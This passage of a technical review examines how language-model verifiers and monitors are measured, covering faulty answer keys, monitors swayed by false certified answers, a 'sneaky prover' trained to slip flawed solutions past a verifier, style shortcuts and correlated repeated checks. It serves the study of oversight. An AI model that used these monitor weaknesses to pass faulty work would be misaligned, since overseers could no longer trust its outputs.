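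Working alone, Phi solved 21% of the mathematics problems, 20% of the logic puzzles and 27% of the science questions, so its own ability to solve the problems does not explain the difference. Roytburg and colleagues instead point to what a monitor needs to know. A reader can check a line of algebra from the lines before it, and a step in a logic puzzle from the rules given in the puzzle. But a claim about a chemical reaction may depend on a fact that the reader cannot confirm by reasoning from the text.

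In science, a trace can supply a fact that the weak model lacks. The weak model can use that fact to finish the problem, which raises transfer utility, but as a monitor it can't tell whether the fact is true. Kimi-K2's traces had the highest transfer utility in science, and Phi rejected none of the naturally wrong ones. Phi was also close to chance in science overall, so there was little real variation in its performance for any measure to predict.

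### Errors in the answer key

So far, the answer key has been assumed correct. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, but 5% of the answers that the key marks as wrong are actually correct. The verifier will accept most of those, and each acceptance counts against it. If *e* is the share of "wrong" answers that are really correct, then:

> Measured false acceptance rate = (1 − *e*)*f* + *et*

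This gives 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.95, or about 5.7%, nearly six times the true rate. In about five in six of the apparent false acceptances, the accepted answer is correct. Even a perfect verifier would have a measured rate of 5%, so this test could not distinguish an excellent verifier from a good one.

The distortion grows as the prover improves, because a stronger prover makes fewer real mistakes, so errors in the answer key account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. In the next table, the key is faulty on 5% of questions and the verifier is the same as before. The calculation assumes that the prover does equally well on questions with good and faulty keys and never gives the same wrong answer as the key.

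| Prover's true solving rate | Share of "wrong" answers that are correct | Measured false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 95% | 48.7% | 46.8% |

The verifier seems to get much worse at checking stronger provers, even though its actual false acceptance rate stays at 1%. Faulty answer keys may therefore explain some of the rise in false acceptance that Zhou, Xu and colleagues measured with stronger provers, but only checking the keys would show how much.

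Error rates of this size are realistic for hard questions. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically unsound. With a sample of 99, the underlying rate could be from about 10% to 25%. The questions were text-only and required several steps of reasoning and an exact answer, so the rate may differ in other subjects.

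Some questions have no single right answer. One question, about metal fatigue, required the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles. The answer key used 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it would be marked wrong despite sound reasoning. The researchers dropped 11 questions for problems like this and corrected the key for 14 of the 79 they kept. Three leading models solved 65% of the kept questions on average. If the researchers had not corrected the key for those 14 questions, the example verifier's measured false acceptance rate would have been about 24%, under the same assumptions as in the table.

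A model can also reproduce the key's mistake, especially if it has seen the benchmark during training. The wrong answer then counts as correct, and a verifier that rightly rejects it is marked wrong. If the verifier makes the same mistake as the key and accepts the answer, the scores don't reveal either error.

Experts can look for errors in the key by reviewing every answer that the verifier accepts and the key marks wrong. In the first example, they would review 57 of every 1,000 answers marked wrong and find nearly all of the ones that are actually correct. This review can't find cases where the key and the verifier are both wrong, so experts also need to check a random sample of the answers on which the two agree.

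Kirchner and colleagues had a similar concern about the training problems ChatGPT generated. In a preliminary check, verifiers trained on the generated problems did not differ significantly in test accuracy from those trained on the original ones. This suggests the faulty labels did little harm to training, but it doesn't show how many there were.

### When nobody can write the answer key

Experts can correct an answer key only if they can solve the problems. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when they can't. In this "post-comprehension regime", people may be unable to write problems hard enough for the best models, confirm the reference answers, judge whole solutions or tell a hard problem from an ill-posed one.

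Formal proof checkers remove the need for an answer key when a problem can be stated formally. But many problems can't be stated this way, and a checker only confirms that a solution meets the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant.

Marro and colleagues therefore replace the answer key with criticism. An answer is "critique-resilient" if no critic produces a specific objection that a judge upholds within a fixed budget of effort. The objection must include evidence that the judge can check locally, such as a counterexample to one lemma. Someone who cannot certify a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that one step fails.

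In the experiment, eight models each wrote one question and its answer for each of 44 areas of mathematics. A question was admitted only if its author's answer survived criticism from all the other models. The other models then tried to answer it, and the author either accepted or challenged each answer. After a short debate, a panel of uninvolved models voted on the challenge, and people decided any case where the panel was not unanimous.

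The models submitted 1,819 answers to admitted questions. For each answer, the model that wrote the question could accept or challenge it, and 1,201 were accepted and 618 challenged. About two-thirds of the answers therefore passed because a single model raised no objection. Only 44 challenges went to people.

An upheld objection of error shows that an answer is wrong, provided the judge is right. Survival shows only that these critics found nothing. Suppose a share *b* of answers is correct, and critics catch a share *c* of the wrong ones without ever defeating a correct one:

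> Share of answers that survive = *b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)

If 70% of answers are correct and critics catch 90% of the wrong ones, 73% of all answers survive. The same share survives if 46% are correct and critics catch half of the wrong ones. In the first case, 96% of the surviving answers are correct, and in the second, 63%. Without ground truth, we can't tell the two cases apart from the survival rate, so we can't use it to calculate a false acceptance rate.

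Contradictions between surviving answers provide some evidence about missed errors. GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same questions and found 160 pairs (4.2%) that could not both be right. If wrong answers were independent and always contradicted the other answer in the pair, about 2% of surviving answers would be wrong. The true figure could be higher, because two models that make the same mistake do not contradict each other. Neither do two faulty proofs of the same true statement, and many of the questions asked for proofs.

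The contradictions were concentrated among weak models, appearing in about 14 to 18% of pairs that included GPT-3.5 but in at most 0.4% of pairs between the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the method misses fewer errors as models improve. But contradictions would also become rarer if strong models increasingly shared the same errors.

The method's rankings matched those from three mathematics competitions fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. This agreement is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because four of the eight models were far better than the other four. A method that separated the two groups but ordered the models within each at random would have an average correlation of about 0.76.

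The evidence that weak judges can settle disputes is more encouraging. GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on critiques agreed with GPT-5.4's 95% of the time. When the researchers replaced the human judges with each of the eight models, the ranking of answerers barely changed. But people had decided few of the cases, and GPT-5.4's verdicts are only a substitute for ground truth.

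Critics can also defeat a correct answer by showing that it omits steps a judge would need to check it. Survival therefore depends on how clearly a model writes as well as on whether it is right. It also depends on the critics. Researchers can rerun the test on the same questions when stronger critics become available, and an answer that survived earlier may then fail.

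## Does accepting a solution show that its reasoning was checked?

Most of the error rates so far come from studies that label a solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. A verifier can score well in such a study without reading the argument, because it can solve the problem itself or recall the answer, then accept any solution with the same final answer.

A solution with faulty reasoning also counts as correct if it reaches the right answer. In the question about Shawna's father, a solution could swap the two factors, giving Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 3 × 15 = 45. Shawna's age is wrong, but the final answer of 45 is right, so a verifier that detects the mistake and rejects the solution is scored as wrong.

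### Right answers from faulty reasoning

This matters more for some sets of problems than for others. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics look for the earliest error in 3,400 solutions by 12 open models. Each set of problems had equal numbers of right and wrong final answers. The last column below shows the balanced accuracy of accepting a solution whenever its final answer matches the key, when any solution with a faulty step counts as wrong.

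| Problems | Right-answer solutions with a faulty step | Score for comparing answers only |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 0.98 |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 0.92 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 0.88 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% | 0.83 |

The rule accepts every sound solution and rejects a faulty one only when its answer is wrong, so its score is (1 + *w*)/2, where *w* is the share of faulty solutions with a wrong answer. It looks like a good verifier even on Omni-MATH, where it accepts 259 faulty solutions.

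Labelling by final answer probably did little harm in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, which used GSM8K. The models in *ProcessBench* date from 2024 and earlier, so the rates for harder problems may differ now.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning into six types. In one type, an invalid step happens to give the right number, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In another, the "miracle step", the solution jumps to the right answer without deriving it. When the model had to answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. This suggests that the model sometimes remembers the answer and writes an argument that doesn't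 lead to it.

Stronger models also reach right answers through faulty reasoning. On 32 questions, this happened in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are higher than on ordinary problems because the researchers picked questions that a smaller model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. Automatic checks often miss such errors. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, two checks together found fewer than half of the flawed steps in solutions with correct answers.

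### Eight monitors with and without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues measured how much verifiers rely on the final answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. Each solution has one label for its final answer and another for its first false step, if any. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, and two language models debated the labels for all 237. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

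Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained a false step. The paper calls these 24 the critical set.

Eight language models then acted as verifiers, or monitors. They had to say whether a solution contained a false step and name the first one. Each monitor worked under several conditions:

- **Blind:** it saw only the problem and the solution.
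- **Hint:** it also saw the reference answer, with a warning that the answer might be wrong.
- **Certified:** the instructions described the reference answer as correct, but warned that a solution with the right answer could still contain a false step.
- **Revise:** it saw its own blind verdict and the certified answer, and could change its mind.

The table gives averages over the eight monitors. A "faulty" solution is one with at least one false step, so accepting a critical solution counts as a false acceptance here.

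| Measure | Blind | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Sound solutions accepted | 65.5% | 75.7% |
| Faulty solutions accepted | 38.1% | 16.4% |
| Faulty solutions with the first false step correctly named | 26.1% | 37.9% |

A rule that only compares answers would score higher than the average monitor with the certified answer, even though having that answer seems to make the monitors much better. The rule would reject the 83 solutions with wrong answers and accept everything else, for a balanced accuracy of (83/107 + 1)/2, or 0.888. The best blind monitor, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.844. Because the rule ignores the reasoning, it would accept all 24 critical solutions.

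The monitors' improvement came from the solutions that this rule would catch. With the certified answer, false acceptances fell by 29.9 points on solutions with wrong answers but rose by 8.3 points on the critical set, from about 48% to 56%. The 95% interval for the change on the critical set is −3.0 to +19.6 points, so the certified answer may have made no difference there, but there is no sign that it helped. Among solutions with right answers, the monitors' balanced accuracy at separating sound from faulty reasoning was 0.586 without the certified answer and 0.597 with it.

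Giving monitors the certified answer also made differences between them harder to see. Qwen3-32B was close to chance without the answer, with a balanced accuracy of 0.528. When given the answer, it rejected 96.2% of the solutions with wrong answers, almost as many as Fable 5 (98.8%).

In the revise condition, monitors reconsidered their verdicts after seeing the answer. They changed their verdict on 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had accepted, but on only 18.0% of the critical solutions they had accepted. Seeing the answer also led them to withdraw more of their correct objections to critical solutions, by 18.9 percentage points compared with monitors that reconsidered without seeing it.

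### What the 24 critical solutions can show

Most of the errors in the critical set were harmless. Eight were in a line of reasoning that the solution later repaired or abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were mistakes in algebra or arithmetic that did not affect the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of them, the task was to count the values in a spectrum that lie below 14. The solution wrongly gave two of the values as identical, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

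Someone who only wants to know whether the argument supports the answer might reasonably accept the other 22 solutions. Accepting them was still a mistake, because the monitors were instructed to report any false step, but it is weak evidence that they would miss a serious flaw.

The labels are also less certain here than elsewhere. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24. The annotators also knew the right answers, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors in solutions that reached those answers. If so, some of the 130 solutions labeled "sound" are faulty.

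### Swapping the certified answer

The critical solutions might contain errors that are harder to see. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution fixed and changed only which answer they told the monitor was correct. In the example of Shawna's father, this would mean showing a monitor the solution that ends in 75 and telling it that 75 is right. They tested seven of the monitors this way on 82 solutions with wrong answers.

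Rejections fell by 65.9 points when the monitors were given a false certified answer instead of the true one (95% interval 60.2 to 71.1). The monitors also did worse with the false answer than with no answer, with rejections 38.9 points lower.

Some of the lost rejections had correctly identified the error. In 177 cases, a blind monitor had named the correct first false step. Monitors shown the true answer accepted the solution in only 2 of these cases, but when shown the matching false answer, they accepted it in 98.

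For 50 sound solutions, the reverse swap replaced the certified answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The rejection rate rose by 58.0 points. In 165 of the 199 new rejections, the monitor objected to a step in the argument rather than to the conclusion. An objection to a specific step therefore doesn't show that the monitor found the problem by checking that step.

Stronger monitors were no less vulnerable to the false certificate. Fable 5 rejected 83.3% of the solutions with wrong answers when blind but 19.2% when shown the false certificate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate fell from 84.1% to 26.8%.

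A monitor can reasonably use a certified answer. In this dataset, every solution with a wrong answer contained a false step, compared with 24 of the 154 with right answers (16%). If the certificate is reliable, a matching answer is therefore evidence that the reasoning is sound. Yeadon and colleagues accept this, but they object to treating the resulting score as a measure of how well the monitor checks reasoning. The certificate may also be unreliable, since some answer keys are wrong.

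A similar effect appears outside mathematics and physics. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models as judges of the values an AI agent enters when it uses other software, such as the ID of a rental car. They moved the source of the correct value out of the part of the record the judges could see, but left a wrong value there. The judges' areas under the ROC curve fell from 0.92–1.00 to 0.40–0.49, and all four scored the visible wrong value above the correct one.

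The judges in that test lacked information, and the three that could read the full record recovered. But in another test, the researchers paired 59 wrong values with excerpts from the record that contained them. Three judges accepted between 28 and 49 of these values, while the largest judge accepted only 2. The excerpts showed that the values were in the record, which is no evidence that they were the right ones to use.

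### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A verifier that has followed the argument should be able to identify where it fails. The blind monitors in the physics study rejected about 62% of the faulty solutions, but named the correct first false step in only 42% of those rejections. When monitors had the certified answer, they named it in 45%. Having the answer mostly led monitors to reject more solutions, and the share of faulty solutions where they named a step after the true first error rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. This would happen if monitors worked backwards from the wrong conclusion, although the study doesn't establish that they did.

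Some correct locations are luck, because a monitor that picks a step at random will sometimes be right. The paper corrects for this:

> Skill = (observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

Monitors' skill rose from 0.199 to 0.306 when they had the certified answer. The answer therefore helped them find errors, but far less than the rise in balanced accuracy suggests. Counting a neighbouring step as correct barely changes these figures, because it also makes lucky guesses more likely.

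People also disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. The table compares the physicists with the debating models, and six human annotators with each other in a pilot study of 18 solutions.

| Question | Physicists and models | Pairs of annotators in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Is there an error? | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| Which step is the first error? | 51.4% | 43.4% |

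A monitor with perfect judgement would therefore still be marked wrong on the location of some errors. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the models and the final label all agreed on the step, monitors found it 38.2% of the time without the certified answer and 63.2% with it. These are probably the clearest errors, so the rates would probably be lower across the whole set. *ProcessBench* discarded about 30% of its solutions because too few experts agreed, even though the experts had reference solutions.

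Formal notation avoids the disagreement because a program can identify the first substantive error. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) use a small proof language that allows this in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. They found that models often write proofs containing faulty inferences that the same models reject when shown them alone. A verifier may therefore be able to recognise an error and still miss it in a long argument.

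Another approach is to mark every error in a proof and separate the serious ones from the rest. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts do this for 888 model-written proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. The problems ask for a proof, so a verifier can't just compare final answers. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% with an explanation and error location that agreed with the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections were for wrong or incomplete reasons. Across 11 models, the average gap between these two rates was 12.3 percentage points. Another model compared the verifiers' explanations with the experts' analysis, and people agreed with its assessments 96.7% of the time.

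The problem can be worse when judges compare two responses and pick the better one. In *R-Align* (2026), the rate of correct verdicts with unsound justifications was between 36.7% and 62.4% for one judge model, depending on the test, and between 20.1% and 40.0% for another. Gemini-3-Pro decided which justifications were sound, so these rates include its errors.

### Recognising the prover's style

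A verifier can also judge a solution by recognizing who wrote it instead of checking the argument. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, a very small classifier could tell the helpful prover's solutions from the sneaky prover's after the first round, but not by the last round. Such differences in style can greatly inflate a verifier's score.

Suppose a helpful prover and a sneaky prover each write 1,000 solutions, of which 900 of the helpful prover's and 50 of the sneaky prover's are right. A verifier that accepts every solution in the helpful prover's style and rejects the rest would accept 900 of the 950 right solutions and 100 of the 1,050 wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.93. Its balanced accuracy would be only 0.50 on either prover's solutions alone, because it would give them all the same verdict.

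A classifier as small as the one in the experiment can probably detect little more than surface features, so the early provers probably differed in ways unrelated to the mathematics.

When Kirchner and colleagues trained both provers with the gated reward instead, the two remained easy to tell apart throughout training, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the verifier learned little about correctness because it could rely on style to tell the provers apart. They did not test this directly, and they acknowledge that poor settings may also have been responsible.

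The classifier shows that a shortcut existed but not whether the verifier used it. A result near chance does not rule out a shortcut, because a larger verifier might pick up stylistic differences that a tiny classifier misses. The balanced best-of-*n* test is better evidence that the verifier improved, because it used only the helpful prover's solutions, so differences between the provers could not raise the score.

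### Tests that separate these explanations

Different shortcuts fail different tests. Suppose solutions carry labels based on their final answers, and the problems are easy enough for the verifier to solve. The results should then look roughly like this:

| What the verifier relies on | Score without the reference answer | Effect of swapping the reference answer | Naming the false step | Score on one prover's solutions |
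|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference answer | Near chance | Verdicts reverse | Poor | High |
| Its own answer or memory | High | Little change | Poor | High |
| The prover's style | High | Little change | Poor | Near chance |
| The steps of the argument | High | Little change | Good | High |

The simplest way to test whether a verifier checks the reasoning is to withhold the reference answer, but a capable verifier can work the answer out, and it can still see the solution's conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues also hid the conclusion by showing monitors one step at a time. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614, and the share of faulty solutions in which monitors identified the faulty step fell from 26.1% to 19.6%. The drop may have other causes, because monitors also had to give a verdict at every step, which creates more chances for a false alarm.

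A swap test can miss a verifier that relies on memorized knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to grade short factual answers against a reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. The models often ignored the wrong reference and rejected answers that matched it. On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong reference, GPT-4o's agreement with the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, though GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

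This looks like the opposite of what happened in physics, where monitors followed the false answer. The difference is probably because the models already knew the facts but could not easily solve the physics questions. Lee and colleagues found that the problem nearly disappeared when the wrong reference matched what the model believed. A verdict that stays the same after a swap may therefore come from memory, and we can tell whether the verifier followed the argument only from the steps it names.

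To test whether a verifier relies on style, researchers can train a small classifier to identify which prover wrote a solution, then score the verifier separately on right and wrong solutions from each prover. They can also remove the question and see whether the verifier's scores change. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that removing the question had little effect on the scores of leading reward models, while changing numbers or disrupting the order of the reasoning had a large effect. A model that gives a solution the same score with or without the question can't be checking whether the solution answers that question.

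Solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning remain the most direct test, because comparing answers can't reveal the error. But collecting enough of them takes a lot of expert work. If a verifier accepts about half of them, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 independent examples. In the physics study, 24 of 237 solutions qualified. At that rate, experts would have to annotate about 3,800 solutions to find 385.

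## Can repeated checks guarantee a low error rate?

Measuring an error rate takes many labelled examples, and the result applies only to solutions like those in the sample. Interactive proofs instead have a mathematical limit on the probability that a single check passes a false claim, and repeating the check lowers that limit.

*Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2008) requires only that the verifier reject a false statement with probability at least 1/2, whatever the prover does. If the verifier repeats the whole process *k* times and accepts only if every run passes, a false statement gets through with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Ten runs bring this below one in 1,000, and 20 runs below one in a million. Under this definition, the verifier never rejects a true statement when the prover follows the protocol, so a true statement still passes every run.

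### Why the errors multiply

The errors multiply only if the limit of 1/2 holds in every run, whatever happened in the earlier ones. The prover may adapt to the dialogue, but it must not be able to predict the next question. Goldreich points out that if it could, it could prepare all its answers in advance, and the exchange would be no better than a written proof. The verifier therefore has to make new random choices in each run.

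A verifier can repeat a protocol one run at a time, or do all the runs at once to save rounds of communication. Both methods reduce the error exponentially if soundness holds against provers with unlimited computing power, but simultaneous runs may not reduce it at all if soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. In *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument*, Haitner cites a protocol whose error, under common cryptographic assumptions, stays at 1/2 for any polynomial number of simultaneous runs.

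That protocol is a cryptographic counterexample and is weak evidence of how language models behave. But Kirchner and colleagues also define soundness against a limited family of provers, so error rates may not multiply across repeated checks in their setting.

### Allowing for mistakes by a human checker

*Trust but Verify* gives the usual bound for a dialogue of *T* rounds as *q*ᵀ, where *q* is the chance that a false claim slips through one round. This assumes a verifier who can reliably identify errors until fatigue sets in. Zhang and colleagues allow the verifier to make mistakes. In their protocol, a person reviews one fixed claim by a language model, such as the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The guarantees depend on three numbers:

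- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person carries out a check correctly.
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest model replies well enough for a true claim to pass.

Each of these limits has to hold whatever the earlier dialogue was. A false claim fails whenever the person carries out the check correctly and the check exposes the error, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). This gives a limit, *r*, on the chance that a false claim passes one check:

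> *r* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The reviewer keeps a running score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/*r* after each passed check. The reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chosen limit on false acceptance, and rejects it as soon as a check fails or the budget of rounds runs out. Clarifying questions use up rounds without changing the score.

If *K* passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, the two guarantees are:

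> Chance of accepting a false claim ≤ δ, whatever the prover does

> Chance of accepting a true claim from an honest model ≥ (*ac*)ᴷ

The first guarantee holds because the score cannot rise on average when the claim is false. In that case, each check multiplies the score by 1/*r* with probability at most *r* and otherwise reduces it to zero. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and does not rise on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. The checks do not need to be independent.

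Suppose a check misses a false claim at most half the time and the person makes a mistake in 3% of checks. Then *r* is 1 − 0.97 × 0.5, or 0.515. The table is for a model whose replies are always adequate.

| Checks | False claim passes them all, at most | True claim passes them all, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 13.7% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 85.9% |
| 7 | 1.0% | 80.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 73.7% |

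(Adding the two error rates gives a simpler but looser limit of 0.53 per check, or 4.2% after five.)

More checks make both true and false claims less likely to pass. The limit on false acceptance therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejection sets a maximum. A reviewer who can tolerate 5% false acceptance and 20% false rejection can use five, six or seven checks. If the limit on false rejection is 10%, these bounds do not guarantee that any number of checks will meet both limits, because the false acceptance limit requires at least five checks and the false rejection limit allows at most three.

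The reviewer's mistakes mainly reduce the chance of accepting true claims. If the reviewer errs in 10% of checks instead of 3%, meeting the 5% target for false acceptance takes six checks instead of five, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls from 86% to 53%.

Nobody has measured *c* for human reviewers, and Zhang and colleagues tested only model verifiers. An average success rate would not be enough, because the limit must also hold when a model gives accurate replies in a form that is harder to check.

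The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim, so it weakens if a model can keep submitting new schedules.

### Where the limit for a single check comes from

Some tasks do have a check that misses a false claim at most half the time. Suppose a model claims that the product of two large matrices, *A* and *B*, is *C*. The reviewer draws a random vector *t* of zeros and ones, then compares *A*(*Bt*) with *Ct*, which takes much less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices. If one entry of *C* is wrong, the two results differ only when the entry of *t* for that column is 1, which happens half the time. If several entries are wrong, their errors can cancel out for some draws, but the chance that the two results match is still at most 1/2. The model has to commit to *C* before the draw, so this limit holds for any prover and any dialogue.

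Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one direct multiplication of 20 × 20 matrices, using the same total effort. Their targets are at most 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection. They assume that the person does the direct multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, so false acceptance could be as high as 6.2%, above the target. With the five smaller checks, false acceptance is at most 3.3% and false rejection at most 8.9%, meeting both targets.

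This advantage depends on assumptions about how demanding each procedure is. If its assumed mental load is halved, direct multiplication also meets both targets, with false acceptance and false rejection rates of 3.4% each.

Conference schedules are much harder to check by sampling. Ten sessions give 100 requirements. Each session has to fit the availability of its speakers and room, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions needs one check for room clashes and another for speaker clashes. The organiser draws a requirement at random and compares the relevant entries with the records. If the schedule violates only one of *J* requirements, a random draw finds it with probability 1/*J*, so *q* is 1 − 1/*J*. The number of passed checks needed is:

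> ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − *c*/*J*), rounded up

For 100 requirements and a 5% limit on false acceptance, the organiser needs 299 checks if they never make a mistake and 332 if they get 90% of checks right. In the second case, the guaranteed chance of accepting a conflict-free schedule is practically zero. If only one round in five checks a random requirement and the others follow up on the dialogue, the number rises from 332 to 1,663, because the follow-up questions have no guaranteed chance of finding a conflict.

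An organiser who never made mistakes could determine whether there was a conflict by checking all 100 requirements once. Sampling without repeats would save few checks, since the organiser would still need 95 to have a 95% chance of finding a single conflict. An organiser who gets only 90% of checks right could miss the conflict even after checking every requirement.

Sampling works better when errors are widespread. If the schedule violated 30 of the 100 requirements, nine error-free random checks would be enough. But a deceptive prover has an incentive to leave only one flaw, and the sneaky prover's flaws became more localised during Kirchner and colleagues' training.

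Complexity theory has a partial answer to this problem. Goldreich describes probabilistically checkable proofs, which are written redundantly so that a verifier can test them by reading a few random places. The chance of accepting a false claim falls exponentially with the number of bits read. However, an algorithm must already be able to check the original proof, so the method does not apply directly to an argument in ordinary prose.

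### When the same errors keep getting through

A language model that judges solutions usually has no such limit. It has an average false acceptance rate, but it may reject one wrong answer every time and accept another every time. If half of all wrong answers always pass and the other half never do, the average rate is still 50% after ten checks, whereas multiplying the rates would give about 0.1%.

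*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* analyses systems that return an answer only if a verifier accepts it *k* times. The checks may be repeated runs of one model or runs of several models with the same blind spots. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check, and the verdicts on it are independent given α, so it passes all *k* checks with probability α*ᵏ*. The system's false acceptance rate is the average of α*ᵏ* over the wrong answers.

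In the paper's main example, half of the answers are correct. The verifier accepts every correct answer and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones. Two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The table covers 1,000 answers, 500 of them wrong, with α drawn from a beta distribution.

| Check | Share of remaining wrong answers it accepts | Wrong answers left | Accepted answers that are correct | The same, if verdicts were independent |
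|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 150 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 77 | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 48 | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 69% | 33 | 93.8% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 74% | 25 | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 9 | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

The first check removes most of the errors that are easy to catch, so the errors that reach later checks are harder to catch. By the fifth check, the verifier accepts about three-quarters of the wrong answers that reach it. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the share predicted if the checks were independent. After ten, the true failure rate is about 3,000 times the predicted one.

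The matrix check avoids this problem because its error limit holds for every wrong product, not just on average. A wrong product that has already passed ten checks still has at least a 50% chance of failing the next one.

### The reliability ceiling

In the example above, reliability keeps rising slowly towards 100%. It stops short of that if some errors fool the verifier every time, because no number of checks will remove them. If these make up a share *s* of the wrong answers, and *b* is the base rate of correct answers, then:

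> Highest possible share of accepted answers that are correct = *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*s*)

With a blind spot *s* of 10%, the ceiling is 91% for a prover that is right 50% of the time and 71% for one that is right 20% of the time.

Extra checks can make accepted answers less reliable when the verifier also rejects correct answers. In another of the paper's examples, the verifier accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, and both rates vary from answer to answer. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 69.0% after one check to 78.7% after five, then falls to 62.3% after 20. By then, only about 1% of the correct answers have passed every check, and those are less likely to pass the next check than the remaining wrong answers.

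The harm from rejecting correct answers depends on what happens after a rejection. If the system can keep generating new answers, rejecting a correct one at random only loses time. But if the verifier systematically rejects correct answers more often than the wrong answers it tends to miss, most of the answers that pass enough repeated checks will be wrong.

### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

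Anyone with an answer key can estimate the correlation by collecting the prover's wrong answers and running the verifier twice on each. Let *m*₁ be the share of verdicts that are acceptances and *m*₂ the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts both times. Then:

> Correlation = (*m*₂ − *m*₁²) / (*m*₁(1 − *m*₁))

Suppose a verifier checks each of 1,000 wrong answers twice and accepts 30% of the time. If its verdicts were independent, it would accept about 90 of the answers both times. If it accepts 153 both times, the correlation between the two verdicts is (0.153 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.3. As in any test of a verifier, the wrong answers should be ones the prover itself produced.

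Two verdicts per answer are not enough to estimate the ceiling. Even with five, an error that passes 97% of the time is hard to distinguish from one that always passes, because it will pass all five checks 86% of the time. In the paper's simulations, a group of errors that always passed gave a ceiling of 91%, while a group that passed 97% of the time gave no ceiling below 100%. The two cases were hard to tell apart with five verdicts per error but clearly different with 50.

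All of the paper's tests use simulated verdicts. With 4,000 simulated errors and a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.274. A curve fitted to eight verdicts per error predicted 95.4% reliability after five checks; the true value was 95.3%. The simulated data followed the theory's assumptions, so the tests show that the estimates work when those assumptions hold. They provide no evidence about the correlation for any real verifier.

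Other evidence suggests that real correlations can be high. The paper cites a test in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors when they were presented as someone else's. Hammond and Adam-Day's trained verifier, working alone, was so consistent on each program that repeating the check would have added little.

The remedy is to add a different kind of check, such as a model from another family, a software tool or an outside source. If two verifiers each always missed 10% of errors, and their blind spots were unrelated, only 1% of errors would always fool both. Adding another model may help much less, because nine leading judge models were worth only about two independent votes.

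### Soundness for every input, success on average

A guarantee against every prover doesn't require the prover itself to be perfect. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to give an answer and then prove it to a verifier, which is an algorithm that people have written for the task. They hold the two to different standards:

> Soundness: for every input, every wrong answer and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*

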